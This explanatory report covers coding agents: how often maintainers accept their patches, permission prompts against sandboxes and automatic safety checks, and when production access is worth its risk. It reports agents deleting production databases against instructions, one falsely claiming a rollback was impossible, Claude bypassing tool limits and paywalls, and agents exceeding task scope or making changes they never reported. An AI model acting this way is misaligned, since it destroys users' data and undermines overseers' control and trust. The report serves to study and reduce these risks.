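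Projects that had merged more of agents' earlier pull requests also accepted more of their performance fixes. Projects that had merged at most 40% of the earlier pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Qi and colleagues found no link between acceptance and either the kind of problem the agent had fixed or the presence of tests. But deletions typically made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes, compared with 15% in rejected ones, and the difference remained when comparing fixes from the same agent and the same project. Maintainers seem to prefer fixes that replace code to fixes that add new code, though nobody has tested whether rewriting a fix in that way would get it accepted.

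### Passing the tests and being accepted

The pull requests in these studies came from an uncontrolled mix of tasks, so the studies can't show how often maintainers would accept a patch that solves a known problem. In a more controlled test by METR (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches that five models wrote for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a model or a person.

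The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the model patches that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests.

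Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions, faults that are easier to fix. Each agent also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. The maintainers also had to work without their usual automatic checks. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better.

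The tests can also be too strict, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. One cause, according to OpenAI, is that programmers often write a test to check one particular change. METR asked its maintainers about patches that had failed, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 tasks. The share was much larger in the audit, which concentrated on tasks that models often failed. Tests that are too loose leave a confined agent's faults for the reviewer to find, while overly strict ones make the agent keep changing code that was already right.

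Some patches need a person's help before they can be merged. Peralta and colleagues examined 364 merged pull requests and found visible help in 15.4%. In half of these, the agent revised its work after a reviewer's comments, and in the other half the reviewer changed the code directly. The help was mostly with missing tests, CI settings and the project's conventions. It was visible in 59% of Copilot's merged pull requests and less than 1% of Codex's. However, a Codex user can correct the agent before opening the pull request, which leaves no trace on GitHub. The researchers also had no record of how long the help took.

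### What a merge proves

A merge proves that someone with permission accepted the change, but it is weaker evidence that the change works. Qi and colleagues rebuilt 30 merged performance fixes and timed the old and new code at three workload sizes, running each version 12 times at each size.

| Result at the largest workload | Merged fixes |
|---|---|
| Clearly faster, and as fast as claimed if the agent gave a figure | 18 |
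| Faster, but by less than the agent claimed | 3 |
| No significant gain | 6 |
| Slower | 3 |

The tests that came with the fixes were little help in telling these apart. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they passed there too, so they couldn't show whether the agent had fixed anything. One test required a function to finish within 100 milliseconds, but the old version already took about 0.04 milliseconds.

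Fourteen of the 30 fixes also changed the software's behavior in ways the agent hadn't mentioned. In ten of these, the new code failed or gave a different answer on inputs the function was meant to handle. One fix sped up a search through a list of keys, but the search could no longer find a key if the user had added the keys in descending order. The project later repaired this.

The true share of useless fixes may be lower than nine in 30, because the researchers chose fixes they could run in isolation, which favors small changes whose gains disappear easily. They also ran 23 rejected fixes that had reported a measurement, and confirmed the claim in only six. This doesn't show that maintainers can recognise a good fix, because the researchers selected and tested the rejected fixes differently, and reviewers had asked for a measurement in only 3% of all rejections.

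Performance improvements are hard to check because an ordinary test can't show that a program has become faster. For agents' work in general, merged code looks no worse than people's. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people and found that the agents' had introduced bugs at a similar or lower rate, with most of the differences not significant. The agents did mostly repetitive, well-defined tasks, so this doesn't show that they would do as well on the harder work that people kept for themselves.

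### Review queues inside companies

Public projects are an imperfect guide to companies because volunteers maintain many of them and strangers can send in work that nobody asked for. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes projects that now allow AI assistance only if contributors disclose it, stay involved and take responsibility for the result. In a company, a colleague has usually asked for the change, so unwanted pull requests should be less common. Company reviewers may also know more about the live system than the agent does. None of the studies of public projects separates agents by their access to production, so they can't show whether lacking that access makes an agent's pull requests harder to accept.

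There is less evidence from inside companies, and most of it concerns AI tools in general. Google's DORA research programme surveys software professionals about how their teams deliver software. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in the amount of software delivered and a 7.2% fall in the stability of delivery. In the 2025 report, higher adoption was associated with more delivery, but still with less stability. These are survey correlations and don't isolate agents that work alone, but they suggest that teams had found ways to release more AI-assisted code without catching all of its faults.

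A queue can form even if agents add only a little work. Suppose a company's reviewers can handle 40 pull requests a day and its programmers open 36. If agents add eight, the queue grows by four a day. After 20 working days, 80 pull requests are waiting, and a new one takes two days to reach a reviewer. A faster agent would make the queue grow faster. Machine-generated edits help somewhat. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, developers at Google used them to resolve 7.5% of reviewers' comments, but reviewers still had to write those comments.

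Older research suggests that adding another approval in response to faulty changes slows delivery and may prevent few failures. In *Accelerate* (2018), a book based on several years of the surveys that became DORA's, Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that teams which needed approval from an outside manager or board released less often and took longer to restore a failed service. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, did better at delivering software. The surveys can't prove that outside approval caused the delays, and the changes came from people who presumably understood their own systems. An agent that has never seen production may need more checking, but a reviewer who knows the service is more likely to catch the agent's mistakes than a board that doesn't.

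Another response is to review only the changes that matter most. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 articles and forum discussions about code review, and found practitioners divided on whether stricter rules slow a team down. They propose that requiring a person's approval for every change adds delay, while requiring it only for risky changes can reduce the wait. They built this theory from what people wrote, and nobody has yet tested it on measured queues. In the example, if ten of the 44 daily pull requests are dependency updates that good tests can clear, reviewers have 34 left to read, and the queue of 80 disappears in about 13 working days.

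## Is it better to ask a person before each action or to fix the limits in advance?

A coding agent that needs approval for every command can use up its user's attention long before it opens a pull request, because the user may have to answer dozens or even hundreds of permission prompts a day. Each prompt pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses an action, such as installing a package or running a script.

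The two main alternatives to asking a person before each action are a sandbox, which lets the agent do anything within fixed limits, and an automatic check, which uses a second model to judge the agent's actions and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that such a check, called auto mode, would replace permission prompts as the default for individual subscribers and teams from 14 August.

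A company can also combine the two. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person, but a second model reviewed them instead. It approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask the user only three times. The proportions depend on the work and on how the company sets up the sandbox.

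### What each way costs

| | Interruptions | Set-up work | Useful work it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Dozens or hundreds a day | Almost none | Little, but the agent stands idle until someone answers |
| Sandbox | Only for actions outside the limits | Someone lists the permitted folders, hosts and commands, and keeps the list up to date | Anything that nobody thought to allow |
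| Automatic check | Few, mostly after repeated blocks | Little at first, though a team may need to list the systems it trusts | A small share of harmless actions |

Approving an action takes seconds, but an agent can wait much longer for someone to respond. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve every action of a simulated assistant spent about eight seconds on each, which adds up to about 13 minutes for 100 prompts. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three pull requests in the morning. If the agent had asked for approval at 10:05 and nobody had answered, it could have been stopped until morning.

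Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that sandboxed agents in the code editor Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. These figures are hard to compare because the two companies measure different things, and their agents may have needed approval for different actions before sandboxing. The reduction also depends on the settings. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox still go through the ordinary approval process unless the user chooses to allow them automatically.

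Someone has to set up the limits first. Suppose this takes four hours and removes 84 of a developer's 100 daily prompts. At eight seconds each, the developer saves 11 minutes a day and recovers the setup time in about a month. If 20 developers share the same settings, together they recover it in about a day. Counting the time that agents spend waiting for approval would shorten these estimates, and counting upkeep would lengthen them.

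OpenAI (2026) describes its own settings of this kind, which specify the folders where Codex may write, the approved and forbidden hosts, and rules for particular commands. One rule lets Codex read the state and logs of Kubernetes systems without asking. If a developer's computer holds credentials for a live system, that one rule is enough to give the agent read access to production.

Limits that are too tight can also block routine work. Betts and colleagues found that even basic build and test commands often need unexpected permissions. At first, Cursor's agents kept retrying blocked commands unchanged. They recovered much better once the error message identified the limit that had blocked the command and, in some cases, included a suggestion to ask for permission.

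An automatic check needs less preparation because it can judge actions that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and edits inside the project skip the check, while a second model checks most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

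When the check wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually needs just one more attempt, because it receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By default, only the repository the agent is working in counts as trusted, so a team that uses other internal systems has to specify them as trusted too.

### How carefully people read prompts

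According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too.

Other evidence suggests that many people do stop reading the prompts. After many similar prompts, users pay less attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission prompts. Only 48% said they read the prompts carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are in such surveys, so the true figures may be worse.

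People who review code carefully don't necessarily review an agent's requests for approval as carefully. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 users of coding agents, in which 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

Users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with the permission checks switched off, which avoids prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide (some cases involved both). For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't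 show what the script will do.

### The experiment with a planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to compare people against auto mode. The testers worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

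| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a likely reason, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked through them fastest.

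Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison, and its testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have read less carefully than people whose own work could be destroyed by a mistake. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions. A check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless, so the 89% needs to be read alongside the 0.4% from the earlier test.

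The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and real mistakes can be less obvious. Anthropic's earlier test included 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and auto mode missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" may not have agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

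Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison may make manual approval look less safe than it is, because users may choose it for their most dangerous work, as Anthropic recommends.

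In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it would still have let 11% of the planted commands through. Willison would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that can do harm.

### Rules that leave the decision for later

In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assistant needed 11 of these for its task. The other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the task.

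| Who decided | Prompts per person | Actions beyond the task that were stopped | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the person | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Rules that the person had set in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

Rules set in advance did worst because people mostly used them to postpone the decision. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The assistant then had to ask, and people approved two-thirds of the requests that went beyond the task. Even for access to private information, which the task never required, only ten of 35 people chose "never". A sandbox with an easy way to approve exceptions could fail in the same way.

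The model had correctly referred all seven unnecessary actions to the person, who then approved 46% of them. If it had blocked every action it doubted, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions that the task needed. A coding agent can often find another way to proceed after a mistaken block, which makes a strict check easier to tolerate.

People caught far more in this experiment than in Anthropic's. This may be because they saw plain descriptions of only 18 actions, while Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among many harmless ones. The participants, tasks and dangers differed too much to be sure.

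Asking more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires a little with each request. Suppose an agent attempts 200 actions, four of them dangerous. A tired user who sees all 200 and catches 5% of the dangerous ones will stop 0.2 on average. If a filter shows the user only ten actions, including three of the dangerous ones, and the user has time to catch half of those three, the user will stop 1.5 on average. The numbers in this example are invented, and the paper's results come from modelling rather than from observing people.

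### Do fewer interruptions lead to more work?

Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for approval about 200 times less often with their automatic check than with manual approval. These figures measure how long agents run without a person, but not whether they finish more useful work.

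Anthropic reports that auto mode users in companies and teams that adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests, which is its closest measure of output. But these users may differ from others. A developer who already runs four agents at once has more to gain from fewer prompts and is more likely to turn on auto mode. A team with good tests may also be quicker to trust it, and would probably produce more pull requests anyway. Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison or whether it allowed for such differences, which could matter a lot. Correcting for them lowered Uber's figure for heavy users of AI tools from 52% to 19%.

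More pull requests also mean more review. In the earlier example of a review queue, a 25% rise in the agents' output would make the queue grow by six a day instead of four.

### Approving a plan or a finished change

Suppose a user asks an agent to make a slow set of tests run faster, and the agent decides to delete the slowest ones. If the user sees this in a plan, they can reject it in seconds. If the agent instead asks before each action, the user sees a command that lists how long each test takes, a few file edits and a command that runs the remaining tests. Each might look reasonable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

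*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how much information different approval requests give the user. Plans and lists of file changes give the most, while most requests in commercial products give the least, showing only the raw command on a single line.

The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with them, but it doesn't show that people catch more dangers. A user may reject a plan because they want a different design. Nobody has repeated Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous step planted in a plan, so the main arguments for plans are the information they contain and the smaller number of decisions they require.

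An agent may also depart from its plan halfway through. The finished change shows what the agent did to the code, and a reviewer can reject it before it affects anyone else. But as CodeReport Global points out, the change doesn't show whether the agent read other files or contacted the network. A sandbox limits those side effects, so the user can ignore most commands and review only what leaves the sandbox.

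Reviewing the work only at the end can waste time if the agent misunderstood the task at the start. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the final result, because one early error can force the agent to start again. For a short bug fix, reviewing the finished change is probably enough. For an overnight migration, spending ten minutes reviewing the plan could keep the whole run from being wasted.

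### Which way suits which work

A sandbox suits work with predictable needs, such as refactoring or fixing tests. It is the most reliable of the three ways to keep an agent from changing production, because nobody has to notice a bad command in time. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends skipping all permission checks only in isolated containers and virtual machines. An agent in such a container therefore needs few prompts, if any. But fixed limits allow good and bad actions alike within the permitted area, so the agent could still delete a day's unsaved work from the project folder.

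An automatic check is more useful when an agent needs many tools and the right decision depends on the request. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. A fixed rule that let Claude assign roles would have allowed this, but the automatic check, called auto mode, detected that the role didn't match the request. In another case, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and auto mode stopped Claude from publishing it on a public site instead.

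Asking a person first suits actions that are rare, hard to undo or dependent on knowledge the agent lacks. Engineers at Nuro and at the health-care company Garner Health use auto mode for most of their work, but keep control of messages that Claude sends to colleagues. A cloud engineer at Gusto verifies each action by hand when Claude works on production infrastructure.

Anthropic also recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It says that auto mode reduces risk for most users but doesn't eliminate it. The experiment suggests that this review works better if the agent does its routine work in a sandbox and then presents one production change, with its expected effects and a way to undo it. An engineer who has already clicked through 50 harmless prompts is less likely to notice a dangerous change to a database.

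## When is access to production worth its risk?

Giving an agent access to production saves people the time they spend looking things up for it and carrying out its changes, but it also creates a risk that the agent will damage a live system. The loss can range from a few minutes' work to a whole database, depending on what the agent's credentials allow and whether someone can undo its actions.

### Two deleted databases

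In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin. SFist (2025) quotes a post in which Lemkin says this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had been working in development but had deleted data from production. At the time, Replit didn't automatically separate development and production databases.

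The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores a database to an earlier state, was impossible. LatestLY quotes Lemkin's later post that "the rollback did work", while Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on data that could still be recovered. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

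The second case comes from PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the live system. The agent hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send one command, which deleted the production database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

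PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane complained that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that Railway hadn't made it obvious which to choose. Those tokens restrict a user to one workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab doesn't mention one that permits only certain operations, so even a narrower token for the live site's domains might have been able to delete its database.

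The volume's backups seemed to have disappeared too, so PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. The next day was a Saturday, and people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports. On 1 May, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its programming interface, a safeguard that already covered deletions made through the dashboard.

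Neither agent needed access to production for its task, so the access had no benefit to justify the damage. Keeping the credentials away from the agents would have prevented both deletions. PocketOS's agent deleted data despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted.

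The cases also don't show how often such failures happen, because nobody has published how many actions agents have taken in production without harm.

### What agents do with vague instructions

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within the limits of a harmless but vague request. They wrote 69 operations tasks, such as deleting a temporary branch, restarting a test service or silencing an alert, and based each on a real incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behavior. Each task had 32 versions of its instruction, which varied in how clearly they stated the action and its target, and in whether a mistake could spread to other people's systems. The agents worked in containers, partly with imitation services, and could act without asking for approval.

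For each task, the researchers listed what the agent should change and what it had to leave alone. They then compared the state of the environment before and after the run. An agent could overstep a boundary in two ways:

- **Wrong target:** It changed something other than the intended object, such as a colleague's branch.
- **Excessive scope:** It did more than the task required, such as deleting every temporary branch when the user wanted only one removed.

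Five combinations of agent and model overstepped at least one boundary in 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The rate was 27.0 to 46.3% when the many runs in which the agent asked a question or stopped without changing anything are also counted.

Naming the exact target helped most. The table shows how often an agent that acted did the right thing and nothing more.

| What varied in the instruction | Clearest version | Vaguest version |
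|---|---|---|
| Which object to change | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| What the user wanted done | 50.9% | 29.4% |

Each figure averages over the other variations, so the 67.9% includes many instructions that named the target but were vague about the action. When the target was unclear, agents usually picked a plausible object from what they could see. They could often recover from a vague description of the action if only one object fitted.

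Agents acted almost as often when warned that a mistake could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). The kind of system mattered more. Agents exceeded the scope in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77% on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with 14 to 38% on other kinds of work. The 77% comes from few tasks, so Ji and colleagues treat it as a trend rather than a precise estimate. A deployment or traffic setting often controls several services, so a change meant for one can affect the others.

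These rates don't predict how often an agent in real use would cause an incident. Most of the instructions were vague by design, and the models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Some actions that counted as violations may have been reasonable alternatives. But agents also made forbidden changes in *Incident-Arena*, where each task had its own permissions, so clear limits don't fully prevent such changes.

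A user who already knows the target can easily write an exact instruction. During an outage, users often don't know the target, because finding the faulty component is part of the job. In that case, the agent can investigate and then name the exact object it proposes to change, so that a person can check it.

Some agents were also much more likely than others to ask questions. Codex's model asked one in 31.8% of runs inside Codex but in only 10.5% inside OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. The researchers suspect that Codex makes it easier for the model to ask the user a question. A team can therefore reduce guessing through its choice of both software and model.

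### Giving up realism for containment

Companies that test models face a similar choice about the live internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, disclosed four kinds of action that Claude should not have taken:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
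- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it cut internet access for all its evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

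This makes the evaluations less realistic, because imitation websites may lack the confusing forms, paywalls and old software of real ones. An offline test could miss the behavior that Anthropic disclosed. But containment is still reasonable, even though the known damage was small, because the operators of the real websites had not agreed to take part in a test and Anthropic couldn't reliably undo what Claude did on their systems.

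The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also no longer provides live internet access as standard in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit the model's use for hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organisations. These runs are a poor guide to the risk from an ordinary coding agent, because the task was to break into a system.

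Confinement lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because sandboxes have had flaws too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company's models made use of misconfigurations, but that none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

### A break-even rule

A company can compare the benefit of access with its risk by putting both in money. Access is worth granting if

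hours saved × cost of an hour > live actions × chance of harm per action × cost of a failure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that access to production would save a team 100 hours of handoffs a month, at $100 an hour. The agent would take 2,000 live actions a month, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. Whether access is worth that risk depends heavily on whether someone can undo the damage.

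| | If nobody can undo the failure | If someone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the time saved | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected failures a month | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cost of one failure | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss a month | $40,000 | $1,000 |
| Net result | −$30,000 | +$9,000 |

The agent is equally reliable in both columns. At 0.2 failures a month, the team can expect one about every five months, and access breaks even if a failure costs $50,000. A small company might want a larger margin, because a loss of $200,000 could bankrupt it before the savings added up.

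An estimate of the damage from a failure should include what customers lose. PocketOS got its data back, but only after its customers had spent a Saturday working without their bookings. Even a reversible deletion is harmful if reversing it takes a day or more.

If a failure costs $200,000, the team could also break even with a more reliable agent that causes harm only once in 40,000 actions, but it would struggle to show that its agent was that reliable. As a rule of thumb, after n actions without harm, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n. It would therefore need 120,000 actions without a failure, which would take five years at 2,000 a month, and it would have replaced the model several times by then.

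A team can measure how long it takes to undo a failure much more easily than it can estimate how often the agent will fail. It can delete a copy of the database, restore it and time the restore. If the restore doesn't work, the team finds out before an agent deletes the real database. Improving backups and undo is therefore likely to reduce the expected loss more reliably than trying to estimate the failure rate.

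### When keeping the agent out does harm

The rule so far favors confinement too much, because it leaves out the harm that delay causes. Suppose an online shop loses $500 in sales for every minute it is down. An engineer takes 20 minutes to get to a computer and restart a service, while an agent with access could do it in two, saving $9,000 in sales. If the shop has two outages a month and a restart fixes half of them, access saves $9,000 a month on top of the value of the saved handoffs, which brings the total monthly benefit to $19,000.

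That figure assumes the agent never makes an outage worse. An agent that restarts the wrong service may cut off customers the outage hadn't affected, and an engineer who arrives later has to work out what the agent changed.

People with access to production also make mistakes. In 2017, before coding agents existed, an engineer at the software company GitLab accidentally deleted data from the production database. Ji and colleagues based some of their tasks on this incident. If a company keeps its agent out of production, people have to make the same live changes, and sometimes they will type the wrong name or run a command on the wrong machine.

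The expected loss should therefore count only the failures that access adds. If people would cause harm once in 20,000 actions, their 2,000 actions a month would lose an average of $20,000, at $200,000 per failure. The agent would lose $40,000, so access adds a loss of only $20,000, compared with a benefit of $19,000. With both corrections, access comes close to breaking even, although its cost had seemed to be four times its benefit. If people failed as often as the agent, access would add no expected loss and would clearly be worthwhile.

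People may be much safer than agents at difficult repairs, as the human database administrators were in *DBA-Bench*. The gap may be smaller with newer models, or for simple work such as restarting a service. A company should compare its agent with the people who would do the job, including a tired engineer just woken by an alert.

### Access in stages

Deciding on all access at once can allow some actions whose expected loss is greater than what they save. In the example, the agent saves 100 hours over 2,000 actions, which is three minutes, or $5, per action. The expected loss is $0.50 for an action that someone can undo and $20 for one that nobody can.

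Now suppose that 1,900 of the 2,000 actions are reversible and 100 are not. Leaving aside outages and people's mistakes, the result for each choice would be:

| What the agent may do | Time saved | Expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 1,900 reversible actions | $9,500 | $950 | $8,550 |
| All 2,000 actions | $10,000 | $2,950 | $7,050 |

The last 100 actions save $500 but add $2,000 to the expected loss, so they are better left to a person, even though full access looks worthwhile overall. Doing them takes a person only five hours a month. Even if people caused half as many failures as the agent on these actions, using the agent would still add $1,000 to the expected loss, twice the saving.

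This is a reason to grant access in stages and to decide separately whether each is worthwhile.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What can go wrong | What to set up first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Query live logs, metrics and masked data | It leaks something sensitive | Masking, and a short list of approved hosts |
| Proposing | Write out an exact change for a person to approve | The person approves the wrong target | A clear statement of the object, the expected effect and the way to undo it |
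| Reversible actions | Restart a service, roll back a release, delete data that stays recoverable | Users lose service, or nobody notices in time to undo the change | A tested undo, an alert, and credentials that allow only these actions |
| Irreversible actions | Erase data permanently, send refunds or emails | The loss is permanent | Approval by a person who has checked the target |

Read access to production would remove many of an agent's round trips, but it isn't always safe. Nobody can undo a leak, so giving an agent unmasked customer records may carry more risk than letting it restart a test server.

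The right stage for an agent can also depend on the task. A team might let it restart services and turn features off during an outage, when every minute of delay does harm, but require it to propose those actions first at other times. For unusual changes, an automatic check can compare the action with the user's request, as Claude Code's auto mode does, though it will miss some dangerous actions.

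Reversible actions also stay reversible only for a limited time. Railway's 48 hours are enough if a deletion takes a website offline immediately. They may not be enough if, on a Friday evening, the agent deletes records that an accountant won't need until the end of the month. The team should choose a period long enough for someone to notice the problem, and the agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to shorten that period or delete the backups.

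The stages work only if the credentials enforce them. At PocketOS, a token created for managing domains could erase a database, so the company had unknowingly granted access that allowed irreversible actions. Before relying on a stage, a team can test it by using the agent's credentials to attempt a forbidden action on a disposable system. If the action succeeds, the restriction exists only in the agent's instructions.

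### What operations agents are allowed to do

Some companies that sell operations agents already divide access in this way. AWS DevOps Agent, for example, can read live systems but needs a person's approval for each change.

Railway's own agent can manage services, diagnose failed deployments and open pull requests. Abdelwahab explains that it holds every destructive operation until the user has reviewed it. This should mean fewer approval requests than AWS's rule, but somebody has to decide correctly which operations are destructive. For example, a restart deletes nothing but can interrupt customers in the middle of a payment.

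Railway can also hide an environment's logs, metrics and settings from team members who aren't administrators, while still letting them trigger a deployment by pushing code. An agent with such an account would have no read access to production but could still change it. To stop the agent from changing production on its own, the team would have to require a person to approve its code before deployment.

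For outside agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, Railway offers an MCP server that issues short-lived tokens, so no long-lived token has to be stored in a file. The user chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the agent can use only a fixed set of tools. If an approved project contains both a test database and a live one, and the agent has a tool that can delete either, it can still choose the wrong one. Abdelwahab's conclusion that these limits mean an agent can't "go rogue" is therefore too strong.
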